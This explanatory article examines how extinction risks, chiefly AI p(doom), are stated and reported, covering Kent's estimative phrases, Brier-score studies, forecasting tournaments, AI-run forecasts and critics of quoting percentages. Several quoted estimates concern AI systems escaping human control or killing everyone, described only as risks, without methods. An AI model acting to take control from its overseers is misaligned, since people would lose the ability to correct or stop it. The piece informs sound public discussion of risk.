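# Communicating small chances of human extinction: numbers, analogies and news reports

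## What a warning about a small chance of catastrophe says

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. The usual candidates are asteroid impacts, nuclear war, engineered diseases and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Experts on these dangers often think the worst outcome is unlikely, at least in any one year. They have to explain that chance to people who don't think in probabilities and who mostly hear about it in news reports. Physicists, seismologists and astronomers have all faced this problem. AI researchers face it now, and they have had a very large audience since September 2026, when a senior researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10%.

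### Why nobody can look the number up

Some probabilities come from counting past events. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) gives two examples: meteorologists forecast tomorrow's rain from physics and centuries of records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash are based on more than a hundred years of aviation data. Extinctions caused by AI can't be counted, because none has happened and nobody would be left to record one. Asteroids are a partial exception, because astronomers can count craters and track the rocks still in orbit, but they have no past case to show whether an impact of a given size would kill every human.

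Experts instead offer a subjective probability, a number for how strongly someone believes an event will happen. Such estimates are legitimate, and they can be checked when a forecaster makes hundreds of them. If the forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 10% chance will have happened about one time in ten. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent much of his career scoring expert predictions, asks forecasters to tie each prediction to something measurable, set a deadline and wait. As Harford (2026) notes in *The problem with P(doom)*, waiting is a problem when the prediction is that all humans will die, since nobody would be left to score it if it came true.

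A person's p(doom) is their subjective probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and it usually comes with no fixed definition or deadline. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, warns at the top of its *List of p(doom) values* that people use different definitions and often leave out the time horizon. It says this makes comparing "a bit difficult", which understates the problem.

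### The six parts of a complete warning

Tetlock's rule requires a warning to specify an event and a deadline. An outside reader needs four more pieces of information to interpret the probability.

1. The event. Losing control of AI for good might still leave billions of people alive, so it isn't the same forecast as extinction. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who has since joined its board, warned in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported those words under a headline about extinction. Some speakers blur the event themselves. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, takes the bracketed phrase from another researcher's warning and asks, reasonably, what is supposed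 to be similarly bad.

2. The deadline. A 10% chance by 2030 and a 10% chance by 2100 call for different responses. Even careful speakers drift here. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that the window for disaster had shrunk to perhaps ten years or less, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese news report. A month later Hinton gave the Guardian a figure for the coming decades, as 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) relates.

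3. The conditions. Christiano's fuller warning starts with an "if": if people build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) without better alignment (methods for making an AI pursue the aims its makers intend), Christiano expects them to lose control of it permanently. A conditional chance can be far higher than the overall one. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% if superintelligence arrives, and the chance of its arriving this decade at 10%, has an overall estimate of 9% from that route. Quote the 90% without the "if" and the warning grows tenfold.

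4. Whose estimate it is. It might be one person's hunch, a company's official position or the median of a survey. Sometimes one person has two. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a companion website whose collection of quotations, *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, gives Hinton's personal estimate in 2024 as more than 50%. Hinton's usual public figure is 10% to 20%. The gap may be a change of mind, or it may be the difference between a private hunch and a figure adjusted towards what colleagues think.

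5. How far others disagree. A reader who hears one number from one expert will tend to assume that the field roughly agrees with it.

6. What the number rests on. It could be a count, a model, a long argument or a feeling. Hinton is unusually frank about this. Anyone who estimates such probabilities, Hinton told CNN in August 2026, is "really just making a wild guess".

By itself, the phrase "over 10% within the next decade" has a deadline but nothing else on the list. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reprints the full post by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. The post also gives a clear event, AI killing all humans, and the words "I personally think" mark the estimate as Hubinger's own and not Anthropic's.

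Hubinger's post gives only some of the conditions behind its estimate. It adds that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to have one, but it doesn't specify whether the 10% assumes that superintelligence arrives within the decade or already allows for the chance that it doesn't. Maxwell fills that gap in the opening sentence by writing that the 10% applies "without proper safeguards", a condition Hubinger never attached to it. The post also leaves out how far other experts disagree and what the figure is based on. The figure is given only as more than 10%, which could mean 11% or 90%. A short reply on X has little room for all six parts, but this one still includes more of them than a bare p(doom) does.

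### What the number amounts to

People know many familiar risks as yearly figures, so it helps to convert a ten-year risk into a yearly one. Suppose the risk, r, is the same every year. The probability that humanity survives ten years is then (1 − r)¹⁰. If the risk over the decade is 10%, this probability is 0.9, so r = 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05% a year. Dividing by ten gives 1%, which is close enough here, but division is inaccurate for large risks. An 80% risk over ten years is about 15% a year, while dividing by ten gives 8%.

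The same calculation shows how much the risk depends on the period it covers. A steady risk of 1.05% a year sounds small, but it comes to about 54% between now and 2100.

The assumption of a steady risk is probably wrong for AI. Maxwell reports that Hubinger considers the danger from existing models low and worries about later systems that could improve themselves. If the risk were zero for the first five years and steady for the next five, it would be about 2.1% in each of those last five years. The 1.05% figure is useful for comparing warnings, but it shouldn't be taken as a forecast for next year.

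The other standard calculation is the expected loss, which multiplies the chance of an outcome by its size. A 1% chance of losing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 80 million, roughly the death toll of the Second World War. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that if mathematicians could cut the risk by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This is why people who think the chance is tiny can still think it deserves a great deal of attention.

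The expected loss of 80 million is a weight for comparing this risk with other uses of money and effort, not a prediction that 80 million people will die. Either everyone dies or, as far as this risk goes, nobody does. The figure is also only as reliable as the probability used to calculate it, and would be 8 million at 0.1% or 800 million at 10%. It counts only people now alive, but Benthall points out that the full exposure would run from the catastrophe until the sun burns out. The reference to humanity's prospects in the definition of existential risk covers this sort of loss.

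### Is the risk of AI catastrophe even low?

Published estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe differ so much that calling it small means taking a side in the debate. The lowest estimates come from the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems do the forecasting. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton, is near the bottom too. He isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is somewhere in the lower middle, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) includes his figure. Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy give the highest estimates.

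| Who | Estimate | What the outcome is | Deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRO's AI forecasters | under 0.5%; under 5% | AI kills about a tenth of the world's people | 2030; 2050 | Harford |
| Yann LeCun | no figure; "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "doom", undefined | none | Scribner |
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years | Maxwell |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | human extinction | coming decades | 凤凰网 |
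| Elon Musk | about 20% | "doom", undefined | none | Scribner |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none | Axios |
| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | over 80% | "doom", which Shendruk takes as extinction | none | Shendruk |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | over 95% | "doom", which Shendruk takes as extinction | none | Shendruk |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.99% | "doom", undefined | none | Scribner |

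Some of this spread comes from people answering different questions. Amodei's "really, really badly" could include outcomes that leave most people alive, so the 25% doesn't show that Amodei is more worried about extinction than Hinton is. But different definitions can't explain all of the spread, and in one case they hide part of the disagreement. AIRO's event, the death of at least a tenth of humanity, is much broader than Hubinger's, the death of everyone, so it should be more likely. Yet AIRO's estimate of under 5% by 2050 is at most about 0.2% a year, while Hubinger's figure for the narrower event is at least 1.05% a year. They disagree by a factor of five or more, even before allowing for the difference in outcome.

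The table also lists only people who volunteered a number or became known for one, so it isn't a representative sample. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, for instance, the median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was below 5% even among the most worried group of specialists.

So calling AI a low-probability risk takes a side. Yudkowsky thinks survival is the small chance. Gowers remarks that a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years is not an extreme position in some circles, and Hinton told the BBC that an estimate of only 1% would be foolish. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* reports that Huang, the head of the chip maker, regards the whole exercise as irresponsible and unscientific. Someone warning the public about an asteroid can start from an orbit that other astronomers accept, but people warning about AI have no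 such agreed starting point. That is a good reason to include the fifth part, the disagreement, and probably also why speakers tend to leave it out.

### From an estimate to a decision

An estimate begins as a belief, often a vague one. According to Axios, people inside an AI lab can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. The speaker turns the belief into a round number and a few words, which an editor then has to fit into a headline. CBS News' headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, leaves out the time frame of a decade. Maxwell's headline includes the decade but leaves out "more than". Shendruk's article, which criticizes loose numbers, changes "within the next decade" to "by 2030", which more than doubles the implied yearly risk.

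Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most non-technical people who hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job title will take it for an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such an event. Gold cites no survey, but the claim is plausible. Officials and politicians then respond to the number and the alarm around it. Within days of Hubinger's post, Darren Jones, a former British Treasury minister, was calling for a multinational treaty on superintelligent AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was arranging a briefing for fellow US senators.

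Experts who know that their words will be relayed this way speak about the risk in four ways. Some, such as Hubinger, state a number, on the grounds that a percentage with a deadline commits the speaker to a definite claim. Others, such as Gold, refuse to give one, because a percentage sounds like the result of a measurement that nobody has made. Yudkowsky and Soares put a blunt warning in the title of their book, which gives a condition and an outcome but no percentage. Critics such as Shendruk and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus would rather talk about the harm AI is already doing. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus calls the extinction scenarios "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies".

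## The case for stating a number

Someone who warns of a danger in words usually has at least rough odds in mind. If the warning leaves out the odds, the listener has to guess them and may guess badly. Intelligence analysts ran into this problem decades before people began asking for estimates of p(doom), and one of their standard examples is a failed invasion.

### A "fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs

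In early 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff assessed a CIA plan to overthrow Fidel Castro by landing a force of Cuban exiles. Friedman, Baker and colleagues retell the story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, drawing on a 1979 history by Peter Wyden. The chiefs privately put the odds of success at about 30%, but their written assessment gave the plan "a fair chance". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote it, thought readers would take this to mean "not too good". President Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable and approved the invasion, which failed within days. In 1977 Gray was still troubled that he had not insisted on figures.

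The chiefs' conclusions contain no percentage in the State Department's edition of the *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, so the 30% depends on Wyden's account, published eighteen years later. The chiefs wrote that ultimate success would depend on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces, and admitted that their view of the exiles' fighting ability came from second- and third-hand reports. They were judging an earlier plan, for a landing near the port of Trinidad, as the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X* notes. A bare "30%" would also have been an incomplete warning, because it would not have mentioned the possible need for an uprising, which never came. But it would probably have stopped Kennedy from mistaking poor odds for good ones.

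### Kent's table of odds

Sherman Kent, of the CIA's Office of National Estimates, had met the same problem ten years earlier. In March 1951 the office reported that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, as Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability*, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

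Kent found this second discovery more worrying than the first. A board of experts had worked over a draft and agreed on its wording without noticing that some of them expected an attack and others didn't. If each had written down a percentage, they would have seen the disagreement at once.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the meanings of the words. They first assigned odds to eleven phrases, then decided the distinctions were finer than their evidence could support. On the second attempt, they started from the numbers and kept five phrases.

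| Phrase | Odds | Give or take about |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

Some of Kent's colleagues laughed, and others objected that he was giving language a bogus precision. Kent called these opponents "poets" and gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary, although American intelligence agencies later adopted similar scales. The poets' preferred phrases did hide differences in meaning. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark's companion survey, found general agreement about "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions.

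Kent's table works badly for extinction. "Almost certainly not" covers roughly 2% to 12%, so a 10% chance that AI kills everyone would be described as "AI will almost certainly not kill everyone". Kent saw a milder version of this problem at 30%. A 30% chance of an important event is highly significant, but "improbable" makes it sound much less so than the writer intends. A speaker who gives a percentage doesn't have to choose between a phrase that reassures and one that alarms.

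Kent also thought that some important events can't be given odds at all. For these, the analyst should write "possible", with no adjective in front of it, and stop. Critics of p(doom) could fairly cite Kent here, since an event with no precedent looks like one of these. But Kent says that when analysts refuse to estimate, clients tend to threaten to ask somebody who knows less. Kent's office sometimes gave in and published figures with heavy warnings. Once it had to produce tables on how a foreign power might divide its nuclear material among weapons that didn't yet exist. The staff overprinted the tables in red with an instruction never to use them without the caveats, a safeguard that nobody has found a way to attach to a post on X.

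### What rounding costs

Friedman and colleagues, who include Tetlock, tested the poets' objection by checking whether people can tell a 60% chance from a 70% one. If nobody can, the exact figure adds nothing. They used data from the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The data cover 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

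The forecasters had all answered in percentages. To imitate forecasts given in words, the researchers rounded each percentage to the middle of a wider band and measured how much accuracy this lost. They used two bands for phrases such as "we assess that", which imply only that something is more likely than not. They used three bands for low, moderate and high confidence, and seven for the phrases in official guidelines.

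They measured accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 60% chance scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if it happens and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if it doesn't.

Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to each of twenty events and one of them happens, which is perfect calibration. The average score is (19 × 0.05² + 0.95²) / 20 = 0.0475. If each forecast is rounded to the middle of one of two equal bands, every 5% becomes 25% and the score worsens to (19 × 0.25² + 0.75²) / 20 = 0.0875. That is 84% more error, although the forecaster's beliefs haven't changed. With three bands, the 5% becomes 16.7% and the error grows by 29%. With seven, it becomes 7.1% and the error grows by only 1%.

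The tournament data show the same pattern. The figures below are average increases in error. The last column uses the seven phrases that the US Director of National Intelligence defined in 2015, whose probability ranges are narrower at the two ends of the scale.

| Forecasters | Two bands | Three bands | Seven equal bands | Seven official phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 31% | 12% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
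| Untrained people working alone | 15% | 6% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Superforecasters | 562% | 236% | 40% | 6% |

The superforecasters' losses look very large partly because they had so little error to begin with, but vague language still did the most damage to the best forecasts. Once the researchers had allowed for forecasting skill, they found that practice and an hour of training predicted who could benefit from precision, while education and numeracy didn't.

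For most people, though, the official phrases lost less than 1%. The study is therefore a strong case against using two or three vague levels, but only a weak one against a well-defined scale of seven. The calculation also gives words an advantage by assuming that readers know the exact middle of the band each phrase stands for. Readers seldom know this, and even the members of Kent's own board would not have.

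Extinction forecasts mostly fall in the lowest of the seven bands, below about 14%, where the evidence for precision is weaker. Rounding in that band still made the superforecasters much less accurate. For forecasters as a whole, it raised the average error by 3.4% but very slightly improved scores on the median question, so their small percentages may not have contained much reliable detail. The Brier score also barely separates tiny chances. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% scores only 0.0001 worse than a forecast of 0.1%. Forecasts in the tournament were made for an average of 76 days ahead, and these results don't show that people can tell a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 from a 5% chance.

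### Numbers as a starting point for argument

In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, argues that estimates of the chance of extinction are worth publishing even if they are all wrong. He says people who debate policy already rely on forecasts but rarely state them. People who hold a congressional hearing on extinction assume that the chance is above zero and big enough to matter, yet speakers rarely name a starting figure. With a reference set of probabilities, a critic can at least say "I am much less worried than these experts, and this is what they missed."

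Officials also have to decide whether a precaution is worth its cost. Halving a 10% risk prevents ten times as much expected harm as halving a 1% risk, but the phrase "a real danger" could describe either risk.

Karger compares the idea to the surveys that have asked economists for their inflation forecasts since the 1960s. The comparison favours extinction forecasts, which can't be checked against regularly published figures as inflation forecasts can. But published numbers can be useful before anyone knows who is right, because they show where people disagree. The institute's 2022 tournament asked experts and superforecasters for the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. Experts gave 6% and superforecasters 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe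 figure implies that experts expected roughly three in ten such catastrophes to end in extinction, and superforecasters about one in nine. So the two groups differed more over whether a catastrophe would cause extinction than over whether one would happen.

A follow-up project brought together 22 people with opposite views on AI. In Karger's account, the worried group put the risk by 2100 at about 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, but their estimates barely converged. When the organisers then asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including a fall of at least half in the human population, the worried group said 40% and the sceptics 30%. Much of their disagreement was about timing, which a listener could not have learned from hearing only "worried" and "not worried".

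The organisers looked for questions, answerable by 2030, that might bring the groups closer to agreement, but the best one would have narrowed the 25-point gap by only about one point. Karger concedes that nobody knows how to elicit very small probabilities, so all these figures could be too high or too low. Critics go further and argue that such numbers have no basis at all.

### Forecasting disasters that leave survivors

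The argument from scoring seems to fail if nobody can ever score an extinction forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute responds by forecasting smaller disasters as well. Harford said this is attractive because people can observe smaller losses, and these "might well tell us something about larger risks".

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) in September 2026. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes the method. AIRO uses the four AI models that score highest on an index of general capability, with no more than one from each model family. The first four were Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results and submits probabilities with a short rationale, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*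 (2026). The process runs every week, and the published forecast is the median of the four models' forecasts.

Besides the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the models forecast total harm from human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and AI misalignment incidents, at several levels of severity. Harm can cross a threshold through deaths or through an equivalent amount of illness or economic damage. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in economic damage, which values a death at $2.2 million.

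The launch figures for the largest disasters appear below. The experts belong to a panel that the institute surveyed with similar questions in May and June 2026.

| Deadline | Caused by AI: AIRO | Caused by AI: experts | Any cause: AIRO | Any cause: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – | 0.04% | – |
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

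Harford put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at under 5%, perhaps because the forecasts change from week to week. The models' forecasts imply a risk of 0.01% in the first year, nearly 0.3% a year between 2030 and 2050, and about half that afterwards. Their estimates for 2050 range from 1.5% to 7.5%.

Stating a precise number doesn't keep the rest of a warning from being misreported. The institute's own launch post describes Amodei's 25% as the chance of "human extinction" within the next few decades, but Amodei had spoken of things going "really, really badly".

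The smaller thresholds should eventually give AIRO a track record on AI harms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* put similar questions to experts, superforecasters and members of the public, who estimated the chance of a smaller AI disaster and the losses from cybercrime. But a good record on cybercrime would mainly show that a forecaster understands cybercrime. A run of expensive hacks could pass the $220 billion threshold without killing anyone, and it wouldn't be much evidence about the chance that AI kills everyone. To estimate that chance from smaller harms, a forecaster needs a theory of how small AI disasters are related to large ones, and no such theory has a track record either.

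Four AI models also may not provide four independent opinions. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question, the corresponding range was 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect what people have published, including polls of experts. AIRO asks a different question and has its models do research first, so Kauk's result doesn't refute it, but it is a good reason not to treat agreement among models as confirmation.

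### Does a good record carry over to extinction?

Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how their performance declines on less traditional kinds of question. The partial evidence on how human forecasters' performance declines is discouraging.

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares participants' accuracy on those questions with their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. Superforecasters and experts were also about equally accurate. The short-run results therefore don't help us choose between the superforecasters' 1% estimate of the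 chance of extinction by 2100 and the experts' 6%.

The superforecasters did worse on AI itself. Across four tests of AI ability, they gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with the experts' 24.6%. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found the same ordering over the following period, with superforecasters and the public furthest behind. These results make the superforecasters' record in geopolitics a weaker reason to prefer their low estimates of extinction risk. They don't show that the high estimates are right, since someone can underestimate how fast AI improves and still be correct that it won't kill everyone.

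Rare disasters also make forecasts harder to score. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Applied to extinction, that rule would score perfectly for as long as humanity survived, however high the risk was. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, when the institute hopes to learn whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about the long-term risks.

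## The case against stating a number

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, think nobody's forecasting record can justify putting a percentage on human extinction by AI. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* is the most detailed argument against p(doom), and critics were still quoting it in September 2026. They object to governments limiting what people may do because of these figures, but they don't ask forecasters to stop publishing them.

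### No past cases, no theory and no record

Narayanan and Kapoor open their essay with a made-up forecast. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence. People tend to trust a risk stated as a percentage more than one described in words, because percentages usually come from some method, but a percentage can also be a guess. People can ignore a tipster's odds on a horse race, but they have to obey the law, so a government that restricts them owes them reasons, and a forecaster's unexplained 10% does not count as a reason. The essay's example is a limit on releasing AI models openly, which would burden people now to prevent a speculative harm later.

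A forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can count past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of a reference class, a group of similar drivers. Choosing the class takes judgement, but for car insurance a different choice might change the answer by only 20% or so. For extinction by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it, which is where most of the uncertainty lies. Freitas-Groff (2023) made a more systematic attempt, collecting sets of events that an AI takeover might plausibly belong to and drawing starting probabilities from them. Freitas-Groff warns that the method lacks ideal theoretical grounding and encourages readers to adjust the results by intuition. Estimates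 of extinction risk based on past cases therefore still depend heavily on judgement.

A good theory can let people estimate the chance of an event that has never been observed. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how the frequency falls as the size rises, so they can estimate how often impacts larger than any yet seen will occur. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin farming worldwide. Nothing similar exists for AI. Some forecasters estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it matches the brain's, but that assumption may well be wrong, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control.

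A reader commenting on the essay also argues that AI risk has no baseline without defences. Astronomers can calculate the risk from an asteroid assuming nobody tries to deflect it, and then estimate how much a defence would reduce that risk. The danger from AI comes entirely from what people do, and companies already work on controlling their systems because customers want products that follow instructions.

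*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) shows how hard it is to replace a guess with a model. It splits p(doom) into four component probabilities. No expert had given estimates for the four, so the paper uses "rough numerical guesses", loosely based on what experts have said, including their overall p(doom). The components therefore can't independently support the overall figures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a long survey that takes AI dangers seriously, says there is no standard method for calculating p(doom).

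Without past cases or a theory to work from, a forecaster can only ask people to trust their track record. Narayanan and Kapoor object that being good at predicting elections doesn't show skill at predicting alien landings, and that extinction by AI is just as far from anything forecasters have been scored on. They also argue that track records can't be used to identify forecasters who exaggerate small risks.

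Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters and a large set of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. One forecaster always states the true probability. The other does too, except that he states 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Under the Brier score, stating q when the true probability is p adds (q − p)² to the expected penalty. Only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, so the second forecaster's average extra penalty is 0.01³/3, or about 0.0000003. They calculate that each forecaster would have to make on the order of a trillion forecasts before the better one had a 95% chance of scoring better.

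That number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. In a tournament everyone answers the same ones, so most of the luck affects both equally and cancels out. On the same assumptions, about 80,000 shared questions would be enough, or about 800 to detect a forecaster who never went below 10%. Even 800 is about twice as many as the Good Judgment Project asked in four years, but it isn't hopeless. The objection about subject matter is stronger.

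Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because a high p(doom) can be a way to show commitment among those who work on AI safety. They also blame the logarithmic scoring rule, which gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and turns out to be wrong, and so encourages unsure forecasters to aim high. This last point is weaker, because someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% ought to say about 5%, whatever the scoring rule.

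The essay leaves aside the reasons why estimates might be too low, treating them as less persuasive, and places the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. It recommends that governments choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

### How listeners hear "10%"

Hubinger's post in September 2026 was a reply to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios. Many people saw Hubinger's reply as either a communications blunder or a deliberate use of fear as marketing. Other critics thought the public would mistake the 10% figure for a research finding.

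Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", backed only by the speaker's reputation, and says that pooling many experts' hunches gives only another hunch. Gold contrasts AI researchers with epidemiologists during the COVID pandemic, who had populations to study, earlier outbreaks for comparison and well-tested biological mechanisms. Gold accepts that technical people find it useful to put probabilities on their own beliefs so they can compare and update them, but objects to stating those probabilities in public. Gold would still have researchers warn people and explain how things could go wrong.

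Geoffrey Hinton largely agrees about what the figures are, telling CNN that people who give them are "just giving you their gut feeling", as Scribner reports. In a BBC interview that Harford quotes, he called 10% "not unreasonable" but said that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". He can still consistently dismiss 1% as foolish, as he has done, because some gut feelings fit the evidence better than others. But a listener who hears only the 10% won't know that Hinton thinks so little of the method.

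In *The contagion of fear*, Cantrill (2026) argues more broadly that experts must be especially careful when they raise an alarm, because the public has to trust them on technical matters. Cantrill, who builds computers for a living, draws this lesson from a prank in which a few computer science students ran into a lab full of people writing term papers and shouted that a virus was spreading through the machines. People panicked, pulled out cables and lost work, and some refused to believe the students when they confessed. Coxon had mentioned attacks on infrastructure and "extinction-level bioweapons" without being an expert on either. Cantrill also worries that fear among many experts comes to look like evidence in itself. In a 2023 talk, *Intelligence is not Enough*, Cantrill had already asked where the numbers came from.

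Nobody in the computer lab gave a percentage, though. Cantrill's argument applies to any alarming claim that an expert can't back up, and a researcher who followed Gold's advice and dropped the number could still make such a claim.

None of these critics tested how listeners understand the figures, but Narayanan and Kapoor describe one case in which a figure caused confusion. Lina Khan, while chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave a p(doom) of 15% and called this techno-optimistic, which bewildered experts. Narayanan and Kapoor think experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Khan and the experts disagreed about whether 15% was good news, which suggests that a percentage doesn't mean the same thing to everyone.

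### What AI researchers say worries them most

A team at University College London avoided percentages and asked researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In June and July 2024 the team emailed 99,516 people who had recently written AI papers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 completed surveys, 3,718 of which included an answer to this question. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three per answer. These are the four most common worries and the ones closest to existential risk.

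| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment of humans | 1.0% |

Responsible AI UK, a British research programme, published Karanam's account of the result, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* According to its subtitle, the survey "suggests not". That conclusion is stronger than the survey question can support. Suppose every researcher thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction but worries more about misinformation, which is already happening. Asked the open question, 0% would name extinction, while a survey asking for probabilities would report a median of 5%. Both results would be correct. The 3.4% is a share of people and doesn't measure how likely any of them think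 extinction is, so it doesn't contradict surveys that ask researchers for that probability, such as those by the research group AI Impacts.

The categories also make the results harder to interpret. Adding the answers about control and disempowerment to those about existential risk gives at most 8.4%, close to the share for misinformation. Karanam notes that few people who mentioned misuse described a specific case, so some may have been thinking of scams and others of engineered plagues.

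The sample is large, but only about 5% of the people invited finished the survey. (The 7.6% response rate in the paper seems to count everyone who started.) More than three-quarters of respondents worked in universities, where they may hear less about the most advanced systems than company staff do. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) points out that the survey came before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Hubinger posted two years after the survey, so it can't show what researchers feared by then.

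The survey does support a narrower criticism. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how varied their concerns are. Someone who knew the field only through p(doom) would not guess that so many researchers worry most about misuse or jobs.

### Scenarios and a test of feasibility

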